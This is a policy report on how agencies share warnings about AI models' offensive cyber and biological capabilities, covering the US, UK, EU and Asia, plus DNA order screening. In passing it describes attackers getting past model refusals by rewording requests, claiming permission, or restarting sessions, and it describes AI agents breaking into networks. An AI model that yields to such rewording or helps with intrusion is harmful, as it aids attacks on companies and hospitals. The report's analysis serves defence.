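A legal duty to report flaws would get more of them reported, and EU law already requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. But such a duty could also overwhelm Gold Eagle with trivial reports from companies reporting just to be safe. Better protection for those who report flaws seems more useful while the system is short of analysts. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, made a similar case in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, especially for flaws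 that don't have a fix yet.

The choice of the Treasury is harder to defend. Moussouris pointed out that researchers and vendors have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has neither those relationships nor a mission to coordinate repairs. Stamos wanted the government to restaff CISA instead. The Treasury does know the large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos, and CISA was poorly prepared to take on a big new programme in June. CISA and CERT/CC also seem to do most of the work with vendors, so the Treasury's inexperience may matter more for setting priorities than for coordinating repairs. A department that mainly deals with banks could easily pay too little attention to the software that runs hospitals and water plants.

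### Operators that can't patch quickly

A patch doesn't protect a rural hospital until somebody installs it. The hospital may have one IT employee, and installing the patch may require taking a system out of use and testing it afterwards. A water plant may run equipment so specialised that no patch will ever work on it. If AI doubles the number of patches, these organisations will fall further behind, and each patch they haven't installed gives attackers a clue to a flaw still present in their systems.

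Gold Eagle can reduce the number of decisions that local governments and other small operators have to make. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thought shared information could be particularly valuable to those that can't identify new flaws themselves. Sector groups can then pick out what their members need. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, told its members in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that it was taking part and would pass on what was relevant to them.

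When a utility can't install a patch, the notice should give an alternative, such as blocking remote access to the machine or putting a firewall in front of it. The utility could often do this before a patch exists, which matters if attackers have the exploit a week earlier. But an instruction to block a particular connection can reveal where the flaw is, so Gold Eagle would have to decide how much to tell thousands of small operators while the vendor is still repairing it.

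## What the UK's NCSC and other national CERTs can do

National CERTs can warn defenders within hours, and some can give orders to private companies, but few have a formal way to receive findings about AI models. Britain has one of the closest working links between a model tester and a national cyber agency. UK AISI tests the models, and the NCSC, a separate body, decides what to tell defenders.

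### From UK AISI to the NCSC

No published rule seems to require UK AISI to send its findings to the NCSC, but the two work together before there are any findings. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC helped review the security architecture of Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated network. NCSC staff therefore knew what the test could measure before anyone ran it.

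On 1 December 2026, UK AISI announced that two closed OpenAI models had broken into that network without human help. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) the same day. It is a capability warning, since it concerned no particular victim or patchable flaw.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) describes an NCSC warning that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks. The NCSC was most concerned about those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It told organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It also advised them to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and to patch the rest "within hours (rather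 than days)". If nobody can scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, the NCSC advised its owner to assume that someone may already have broken in.

The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, because they trail the best closed models by four to six months. The newest model in the test came out in November, so with that lag alone, open-weight models would match it between March and May. The NCSC's wording allows for a longer delay, but a hospital that needs nine months to replace an old remote-access system should probably start now.

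A drawback of publishing on the same day is that any weakness in the test carries over into the warning. Zorz notes that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended, and that no security team was watching the network. The NCSC did caution that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

### The NCSC's tools and powers

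The NCSC's most specific warnings come from Early Warning, a free service for British organisations. An organisation registers its internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC checks them against information about current threats, some of which isn't public. It notifies the organisation if, for example, a computer on its network seems to have malware or an exposed service has a known flaw. The release of a new model doesn't produce information that the NCSC can match to an organisation's addresses, but Early Warning can still help organisations find the exposed systems that the NCSC has told everyone to disconnect.

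The NCSC also writes guidance for particular sectors and helps victims of serious attacks. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed states were behind around three-quarters of them. Private companies that the NCSC has vetted handle many of the less serious cases. The NCSC also learns from incidents which tools attackers are using, which it can't learn from laboratory tests.

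The NCSC is not a regulator and can't order a hospital or a power company to install a patch. It also has no equivalent of the directives that CISA issues to federal agencies. Under regulations from 2018, each sector's own regulator oversees the security of essential services such as energy, water and health. Operators report serious incidents to their regulator within 72 hours, and the NCSC gives the regulators technical advice.

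The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend this system. As introduced in November 2025, it covers data centres and the larger companies that run other organisations' IT, and lets regulators designate critical suppliers. Organisations would have to notify both their regulator and the NCSC of a serious incident within 24 hours, and send them a fuller report within 72. They would also have to report some incidents that were likely to cause serious disruption but hadn't yet done so. Many details depend on later regulations.

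These reports would still concern incidents, so the bill doesn't create a duty to report model findings. Another provision, which could matter more, would let a minister direct a regulated organisation to take specific steps if national security is at risk, such as monitoring its network more closely or isolating a dangerous system. After a warning like the one of 1 December, the government might use this power to turn some of the NCSC's advice into orders. Ministers would have to show that the measures were necessary and proportionate, which would be easier for an order about a particular type of vulnerable equipment than for a general order to patch faster.

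### The rise in attacks since September

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post by three officials dated 24 November, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining agentic offensive frameworks, which CISA warned about six days later, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The NCSC said more than CISA about the models behind the attacks, but it didn't say what share of attackers used open weights.

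Johnson also describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. According to Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without specifying which services to try. Ninety minutes later the model had found and exploited a flaw in how a website handled database queries. Loui said that many attackers do well enough with older open models such as DeepSeek's, because if the model refuses they can start a new session and ask again.

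None of the weaknesses in the British cases were new. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Yet the NCSC also wrote of "an uplift in capability", because the frameworks work fast, try everything, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. Both statements can be true because the attackers could do far more of the same kind of work, which is a large uplift if the number of break-ins depends mainly on how many entry points attackers have time to try.

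*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) lists what the agents were finding: passwords and keys that programmers had left in published code, default passwords, missing login checks, and badly configured cloud systems. The NCSC advised organisations to correct these, starting with access controls. It also advised limiting how many requests one account or session can make. If a system accepts ten login attempts a minute, an agent needs nearly 17 hours to try 10,000 stolen passwords against an account, which gives somebody time to notice.

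The frameworks should be fairly easy to notice for now, because they generate a lot of traffic and interact with almost everything they find. The NCSC told defenders to watch for rapid retries and unusual volumes of requests, but warned that future frameworks might be quieter.

The NCSC published no count of incidents, so outsiders can't tell how large the rise was. The timing of the rise is also a little puzzling, because on 3 November, three weeks before the post, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks grow in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Perhaps the NCSC needed those weeks to collect and investigate reports from the autumn. Or both accounts may be right, because the attacks in the November post exploited old weaknesses, not the newly discovered flaws.

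### The Five Eyes statement

The most prominent general warning of 2026 came before this rise. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), dated 22 June, is a three-page statement to business leaders from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. The heads of the four non-US cyber security centres signed it, as did CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, and the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, but CAISI and UK AISI did not.

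The agencies said they expected frontier models, the most advanced ones, to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months," but didn't specify what would happen in that time. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took them to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become widely available to the public, but the statement doesn't mention open-weight models or public availability. CyberScoop also notes that the agencies cited no secret sources for their conclusion, and the statement contains no test results either.

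A month later Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, and the NCSC dates the rise in real attacks to September. The prediction was about right on most readings, but it was so vague that it could hardly have been wrong.

The statement asked organisations to do five things:

- Reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach.
- Install security updates faster.
- Deal with old systems that no longer get updates.
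- Limit who can use critical systems, and require strong logins.
- Rehearse the response to a break-in.

"These actions are not new, but are now urgent", the agencies wrote. Their statement, published that Monday, gave network managers nothing to do that they couldn't have done before. It named no flaw to patch, no address to block and no model to watch for, and it didn't define "faster".

He could, however, show the statement to his board. In it, six agency heads told executives to give their security staff "authority and resources" and to reconsider old trade-offs, such as keeping an unsupported system because replacing it is expensive. They may carry more weight in a budget meeting than one IT manager. Four days earlier, New Zealand's cyber security centre had published separate advice for technical staff, *Frontier AI* (NCSC NZ, 2026), but it too mainly recommended reviewing existing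 security controls.

The NCSC's warning of 1 December was more useful because a company could use it to check whether it patches within hours, whether its risk analysis predates 2026, and whether it will be ready for capable open-weight models in 2027. The NCSC could be this specific largely because it had a test result to work from. Much earlier, it had made a general forecast, in an assessment of the period to 2027, that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws.

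### Whether limits on the strongest models still help

The US government had just restricted two of Anthropic's closed models when the Five Eyes statement came out. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), published in the online magazine Lawfare, argued that such limits had become pointless. Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in January, had been competitive with the best closed models of two months earlier on structured security tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren thought open models were already speeding up the work of expert attackers.

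Uren's main example is a hacker who was not an expert. According to a report by the security firm OALABS Research, the hacker used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. His prompts were vague, and he carelessly edited his CV on a server from which he launched attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus flagged nine. Each time, he got past the objection by rewording the request and saying he had permission. Uren believed that Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a person's own machine, could now do the same work.

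He concluded that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". Governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer, and focus on securing networks.

The usual reply is that a limit doesn't have to last to be useful. According to CyberScoop, restricted-access programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are meant to give defenders a head start in finding and fixing flaws. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the government was using the models to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. Software makers have used the time too. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September they had released patches at record rates since the Five Eyes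 warning, and that attacks had not yet risen comparably. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the developers of Linux had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

The two sides are partly talking about different attacks. A delay helps with flaws that only the strongest models can find, if users install the patches before open models catch up. It does very little about default passwords and forgotten keys, which weaker models find easily, and those are what the NCSC saw attackers exploiting this autumn. Uren is probably right that limits on closed models wouldn't have prevented most of these attacks. But that doesn't mean a few months of restricted access are worthless, and the record number of patches suggests they aren't. Both sides want governments to spend the time on defence.

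Defenders may also need the time because they can't automate as freely as attackers. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that autonomous AI defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker's agent can fail many times and keep trying, but a defender's agent could harm patients by wrongly disconnecting a single hospital system.

### The European Union

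The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, requires national CSIRTs to monitor threats and send early warnings and alerts to important organisations. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly, as "any potential circumstance, event or action" that could harm information systems or the people who use them. The release of a model that can break into company networks seems to fit that definition. The American information-sharing law of 2015 defines a threat more narrowly, as an action.

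The directive also gives outside researchers who can't find anyone to tell in Washington somewhere else to report. Any organisation may voluntarily report a cyber threat to a CSIRT, even if the directive doesn't otherwise apply to it, and the report can't create new obligations for the sender. The CSIRT may have nobody who can test a model, but it can accept the report. How well this works varies by country, partly because many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for putting the directive into national law.

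National teams exchange information through the CSIRTs Network, so a warning that reaches one team can quickly reach the others. Each can then translate it and decide who in its country needs it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the network's secretariat and maintains a European database of software flaws. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, is also a member. It has direct experience of the problem, since attackers reportedly used ARTEX to break into the European Commission's systems in October.

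Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. The reports go through a single platform to a national CSIRT and ENISA. The CSIRT normally passes them to its counterparts in countries where the product is on sale, but it can delay sharing details if doing so would be too risky.

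An attack triggers this duty, much as it triggers an entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Moonshot would not have to report that Kimi K3 can attack other people's networks, because that ability is not a flaw in Kimi K3. If attackers used the model to exploit a flaw in a firewall, the firewall's manufacturer would have to report the exploited flaw, probably without knowing that a model was involved. The Act also lets anyone voluntarily report threats that could make a product riskier to use, so a tester who found that an open-weight model was good at breaking into one brand of firewall could report it.

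The AI Office receives the most detailed reports about models in Europe, but the AI Act doesn't appear to require it to send them to CSIRTs. It can share information with national authorities, and the Commission, to which it belongs, attends the CSIRTs Network as an observer. An official could therefore raise a finding there, subject to rules that protect companies' trade secrets, but someone in the AI Office would first have to recognise that a risk report about a model also matters to network defenders. A written duty to notify the CSIRTs Network of serious cyber findings would be a small change compared with the powers the Commission already has.

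### Japan, Singapore and India

National teams elsewhere differ most in whether they can give orders.

| Agency | Can it give orders to companies? | Deadline for companies to report incidents |
|---|---|---|
| UK NCSC | No, but sector regulators can | 72 hours, to the regulator; 24 hours for initial notice under the new bill |
| National CSIRTs in the EU | Usually not, but national supervisors can | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for more detail |
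| JPCERT/CC (Japan) | No | None of its own |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Yes, to owners of critical systems | 2 hours, for critical systems |
| CERT-In (India) | Yes, to almost any organisation | 6 hours |

Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of IPA, a government-backed agency. Since 2004, IPA has received reports of software flaws and the independent JPCERT/CC has contacted the vendors. When the institute tested how well GLM-5.3 could develop exploits, the finding was therefore already inside an organisation that handles flaws every day. Neither IPA nor JPCERT/CC can make a company act on a warning. A law from 2025 will let the police and the armed forces disable servers that attackers are using, but this power too depends on an attack or clear signs of one.

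In Singapore, the national CERT is part of the Cyber Security Agency, whose head can issue written directions to the owners of critical systems such as power and water. The law lets him issue them when he considers it necessary for the systems' security, so he may not have to wait for an attack. After a warning about a new open-weight model, he could presumably order the owners to disconnect certain equipment or patch it within a day.

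India's CERT-In has the broadest formal powers. The law makes it responsible for forecasting and responding to incidents, and lets it issue directions to companies, data centres and "any other person", who commit a crime if they ignore them. But CERT-In counted more than two million incidents in 2024, many of them minor, so it would have to divide its attention between a report about a model and many other cases. Its power to give orders also doesn't help much when it can't say which systems are in danger, as is true of most capability warnings.

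### Contact with China

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so China's national team, CNCERT/CC, would be a natural contact. It belongs to FIRST, a worldwide association of incident response teams, and to a similar group for the Asia-Pacific region. It also has a long-standing arrangement with the Japanese and South Korean teams. Teams mostly use these contacts for practical requests, such as asking another country's team to get an attacking server taken offline. A foreign CERT could use them to pass on a finding about a Chinese model, but there is no public record of one doing so.

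CNCERT/CC would probably understand such a message, since in 2025 it led the drafting of a national AI safety framework that covers misuse and the risks of open models. But political trust is low. CNCERT/CC has publicly accused American intelligence agencies of hacking Chinese companies, and several Western governments have accused Chinese state-backed groups of large espionage campaigns. The arrangement with Japan and South Korea may therefore be a more realistic channel than a direct approach from CISA.

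China's rules on software flaws limit what foreign CERTs can learn from China. Since September 2021, companies that supply software and network equipment in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. Researchers normally may not publish a flaw before a fix is available. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker.

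After an Alibaba engineer reported the Log4j flaw to Apache, China's industry ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the government. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that China's reporting rules might help its state hackers, since the government learns of many flaws before they are patched. Microsoft's evidence was that these hackers' attacks using unpatched flaws increased after the rules took effect, which doesn't prove that they learned of the flaws from the reports.

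Suppose Z.ai finds before a release that its new model can discover serious flaws in an American firewall. Under these rules, Z.ai could tell the firewall's maker about the flaws, but not CISA or the NCSC. The rules don't seem to cover the general finding that the model is good at attacking firewalls, because that isn't a flaw in a product. A Chinese company might still hesitate to share that finding with a foreign government without official approval. The firewall's maker could pass the warning on, and that may be the most likely way for a Western agency to hear of it.

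### Who may read a warning

CERTs mark sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how far they may share them. FIRST maintains the current version, from 2022. It has four colours, one with a stricter variant:

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only, such as the people in a meeting.
- **TLP:AMBER** lets recipients share the message within their organisation and with its clients, if those people need it to protect themselves. **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** leaves out the clients.
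- **TLP:GREEN** allows sharing within a wider community, such as the security staff of other hospitals, but not in public.
- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit.

The choice between AMBER and AMBER+STRICT matters for small organisations such as rural clinics, which often pay an outside company to run their computers. If a CERT marks a warning AMBER, the company can share it with a clinic it serves, but AMBER+STRICT forbids this even if the clinic is at risk.

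A CERT could split a capability warning into parts with different Traffic Light Protocol markings. Suppose UK AISI finds that a new open-weight model can reliably break into a common remote-access product. The NCSC might send the exact method to the manufacturer marked RED, and send hospitals' IT suppliers a notice marked AMBER telling them to restrict the product. It could tell the public, in a notice marked CLEAR, only that attacks on remote-access systems are likely to increase.

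The protocol depends on trust. Breaking it is not in itself a crime, though a team that leaks may stop receiving messages. It is not a system for classifying state secrets, and it can't be used to release information that a government has classified.

### What the AI institutes share

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members mainly share testing methods. They have also run joint exercises in which several institutes give the same model the same tasks and compare the results. A 2025 exercise on AI agents covered hacking. Comparing results helps an institute in Singapore or Canada judge whether it can rely on a British test, and can expose mistakes such as a badly translated prompt or a faulty scaffold.

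The network doesn't appear to have an alert system or to require members to tell one another about a dangerous model, though two members can share results directly, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3. It also has no common rules on who may see an unpublished finding. Such rules would be useful because some members' results come from closed models that companies lent them in confidence.

CERTs have much wider connections than AI safety institutes. FIRST has more than 800 member teams in over 100 countries, while the institutes' network has ten members. If UK AISI shared an unpublished finding only with other institutes, it would not reach India, Brazil or most of Africa, where attackers can use the same downloaded model against hospitals and banks. The NCSC could send the warning to those countries' teams the same day.

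## Who acts on a warning about biological uplift

A warning that an open-weight model helps people work with dangerous pathogens has no obvious recipient. In both the United States and Britain, health agencies, security departments, laboratories and science offices share the work of preventing and detecting biological attacks, and none of them does for biology what CISA does for computer networks. The most useful thing officials can do quickly is improve the checks that DNA suppliers run on the orders they receive. In the United States, this has been NIST's job since November 2026. No agency is clearly responsible for most of the other jobs. There is little published evidence on how much open-weight models help in a real laboratory.

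### Why the cyber route doesn't carry over

When a model becomes good at finding software flaws, defenders can use it to find the flaws first and patch them. Biology has no real equivalent. The first Covid-19 vaccines set a record by reaching the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Vaccine makers also can't tell from a capability warning which disease to work on, so officials can only spend more on measures that help against many diseases, such as surveillance, protective equipment and faster vaccine production. These can take years to build.

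CISA can scan the internet for machines with a known flaw and contact their owners. A health agency has no comparable list of people to contact, because nearly everyone might be susceptible to a new disease. CISA also waits for evidence of an attack before it adds a flaw to its catalogue, but a health agency can't wait for that evidence, since a single attack could be a catastrophe.

Gold Eagle, the NSA's classified benchmark and the 2015 information-sharing law all cover cyber threats but not biological ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.

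The details of a biological warning also stay dangerous for longer than those of a software flaw, which are of little use to an attacker once users have patched the program. A description of what a released model can do in biology may remain useful to an attacker for as long as people have copies of the model.

### How the institutes test biological ability

UK AISI has published more about its biological tests than CAISI has. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a set of more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Specialists, most with PhDs, scored 38 percent. The best models released by October 2025 scored up to 60 percent higher, or about 61 percent. On questions about troubleshooting biology experiments, experts scored 44 percent and the best models scored just over 80 percent.

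The institute also asks models to write complete laboratory instructions. Other AI models grade the instructions on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing. Staff have checked some of the instructions in a laboratory. Models first wrote workable instructions in late 2024.

To measure uplift, UK AISI compared non-experts who used leading models with a control group that had only the internet. The odds of writing workable instructions for a sensitive procedure were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this is a ratio of odds, the share of people who succeeded was less than 4.7 times as high. If, hypothetically, 20 percent of the control group had succeeded, 54 percent of the model group would have. That would still be a large effect, but only on written plans, which people would then have to carry out.

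CAISI's biological work is harder to follow. NIST's examples of its testing partners are the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The health department isn't among them, although its National Institutes of Health (NIH) belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce, as do Energy Department laboratories that can do classified work. UK AISI works with the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Results from classified tests may never become public.

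### From written answers to laboratory work

The largest public laboratory trial found no significant uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks that resemble parts of sensitive work with viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading closed models without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks.

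So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out an important effect. The confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from 0.24 to 2.6 times the other group's rate. By the same standard formula as before, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. A pooled analysis of all five tasks, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, put the uplift at about 1.4 times, though this could also be chance. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

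Some experts took the result as evidence that hands-on skill is the main barrier, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, support the second explanation, at least in part. They work for SecureBio, a biosecurity research group that reanalysed the trial with the think tank RAND. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, and transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice. The 12 who finished were therefore 41 percent of those who could have succeeded, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original analysis.

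The 41 percent figure may be somewhat misleading, because people who chose correctly were probably also more careful in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could well show more uplift.

Other evidence also points to more uplift than the trial found, but it is either incomplete or based on written work:

- UK AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more did better. It hasn't published the full results. Hong and colleagues found no clear advantage for heavier users in the one task where they could check.
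- *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found novices with models about four times as accurate as novices without them on computer-based tasks. The novices did worse than the models did alone, so they may not have known when to trust the answers.
- In 2026 Anthropic tested 33 biologists with PhDs on planning tasks. Their average score was 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without one, but none of the plans was fully workable.

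No published trial seems to have measured how much models help experts in a laboratory. Experts have fewer practical skills to learn and can spot bad advice, so they may become dangerous with a model's help before novices do.

The evidence is therefore strong that models can answer difficult biology questions, fairly strong that they help people plan, and weak that they help people do the laboratory work. This evidence also goes out of date quickly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) called OpenAI's latest closed model "highly capable" but found no distinct step change in its biological abilities from earlier models.

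### What is known about open-weight models

CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 describes one of the few government tests that cover biology and name an open-weight model. It found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, "not accuracy", so a model that confidently gave wrong answers could score as highly as one that gave correct ones. The result therefore shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards are weak, without establishing that the model provides uplift.

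The same report contains some indirect evidence of GLM-5.2's ability. The model scored 91 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, while three leading American models scored between 91 and 96. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. All the models in UK AISI's trends report came out before GPT-5.2, so open-weight models may now do about as well as those models on the report's biology questions. No government seems to have published a test of this.

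UK AISI and CAISI focused their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on hacking, and UK AISI did the same in its assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The public therefore knows in some detail how these two models attack a network but almost nothing about how well they help with laboratory work, though the institutes may have tested this privately.

A developer can also test how dangerous its model could become if malicious users modified it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a test from August 2025 in which OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible on tasks related to biological threats. The trained model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its threshold for high biological risk. This is better evidence than a test of refusals, but it came from the developer and concerns a model that is now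 well behind the best open ones.

### Specialised biological models

Some AI models learn from biological data instead of ordinary text. Researchers use them to predict the shape of proteins or to design new ones, for example for medicines. These models can be very small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a genomics model with 200 million parameters outperformed one with 40 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up 0.4 gigabytes and would fit on a phone, whereas Kimi K3 needs about 20 expensive chips.

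Rules based on computing power also don't cover small models. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences that was a thousand times lower than its threshold for other models. That threshold ended when the order was revoked, and California's law has no similar threshold.

Developers typically publish the weights of these specialised models. One possible safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that this reduced the targeted abilities of protein models with little harm to their other abilities, but that further training could undo the protection.

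Another option is to keep a sensitive tool private and give access only to approved researchers. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents, including open-weight ones, could get around this by rebuilding a tool from limited information. The agents had training data, a fixed computing budget and no internet access. They reproduced some tools fairly well but had little success with a very complex one. They showed signs of partly remembering published code, so the results may overstate how well they would do with a tool that had always been secret. A general model that is poor at biology could therefore still create biological risk if it is good at programming.

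### The possible recipients

UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) says that the institute's chemistry and biology team shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. Until its trends report, UK AISI had shared its results mainly this way. The team may therefore have given warnings that never became public, but the paper doesn't name DNA suppliers, hospitals or university laboratories as recipients. Another agency would have to pass the finding on to them.

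| Body | What it could do after a warning | Condition in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Change how DNA suppliers screen orders | Working, but without assured money for its new duties |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Change the rules on DNA orders and risky research, and bring agencies together | Working |
| US health department's preparedness office (ASPR) | Pay for vaccines, drugs and tests, and adjust the national stockpile | Exists, though the department announced in 2025 that it would merge it into the CDC |
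| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Alert doctors and laboratories, and look harder for unusual outbreaks | Working, with far fewer staff than in 2024 |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Assess the threat and adjust its monitoring of city air for pathogens | Unclear, since the administration proposed in 2025 to dissolve the office responsible |
| US Energy Department laboratories | Check the finding, including with classified information | Working, and part of the TRAINS Taskforce |
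| UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) | Alert the health service and adjust surveillance | Working |
| Home Office | Brief counter-terrorism police and have them check security at laboratories | Working |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Revise British guidance for DNA suppliers | Working, but the guidance is voluntary |

None of these bodies seems to have published a plan for responding to a warning about an AI model. The CDC has a network for sending urgent messages to doctors and health departments, normally about outbreaks. After a capability warning, it could ask laboratories to analyse more of the samples they can't identify and to report odd clusters of illness sooner. Both steps would help against natural diseases even if no attack came. But the CDC has lost thousands of employees since January 2025, and the state health departments that do much of the work depend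 heavily on its money.

ASPR has the most money for countermeasures, through an agency called BARDA that pays companies to develop them. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 of BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million. It said the vaccines didn't protect well enough against respiratory infections, but many vaccine scientists disputed this. mRNA is one of the fastest ways to make a vaccine against a new disease, so the decision probably made the country less able to respond to an unknown threat.

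OSTP may be in the best position to turn a CAISI finding into policy, since its head, Michael Kratsios, reportedly also helps manage CAISI. In July the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research that calls for monitoring the dangers of AI. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for "evaluating and reporting" such research (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The policy gives officials a way to reach university laboratories, but not a person working alone with a downloaded model.

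In Britain, UKHSA does much of what the CDC does and has its own high-security laboratories. Under a 2001 law, laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins must notify the Home Secretary, and the police can require them to improve their security. If UK AISI found that a model made stolen samples much more useful to a novice, the police could check the laboratories that hold such materials.

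Several experts want governments to prepare for biological threats in general instead of waiting for a specific one. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) gives recommendations for preventing and detecting attacks, identifying those responsible, and responding. Its title refers to the idea that attackers have less reason to try if a country can recover quickly. A capability warning could help secure funding for this work, but officials would have to start long before the model was released.

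### Screening DNA orders

Most people who wanted to build something dangerous from a computer design would need to get the DNA from a supplier. Suppliers can check who the customer is and compare each order with known DNA sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. This screening is the closest thing biology has to a software patch. It works whichever model the customer used, and a supplier can update its screening software much faster than a company can develop a vaccine.

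Companies began voluntarily screening nucleic acid orders in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. President Trump ordered a replacement for these rules in May 2025, but its terms remained unknown for a year and a half. ASPR's page on the old rules, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice that agencies would revise or replace them. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter asking OSTP whether it was considering tighter rules and what powers it lacked.

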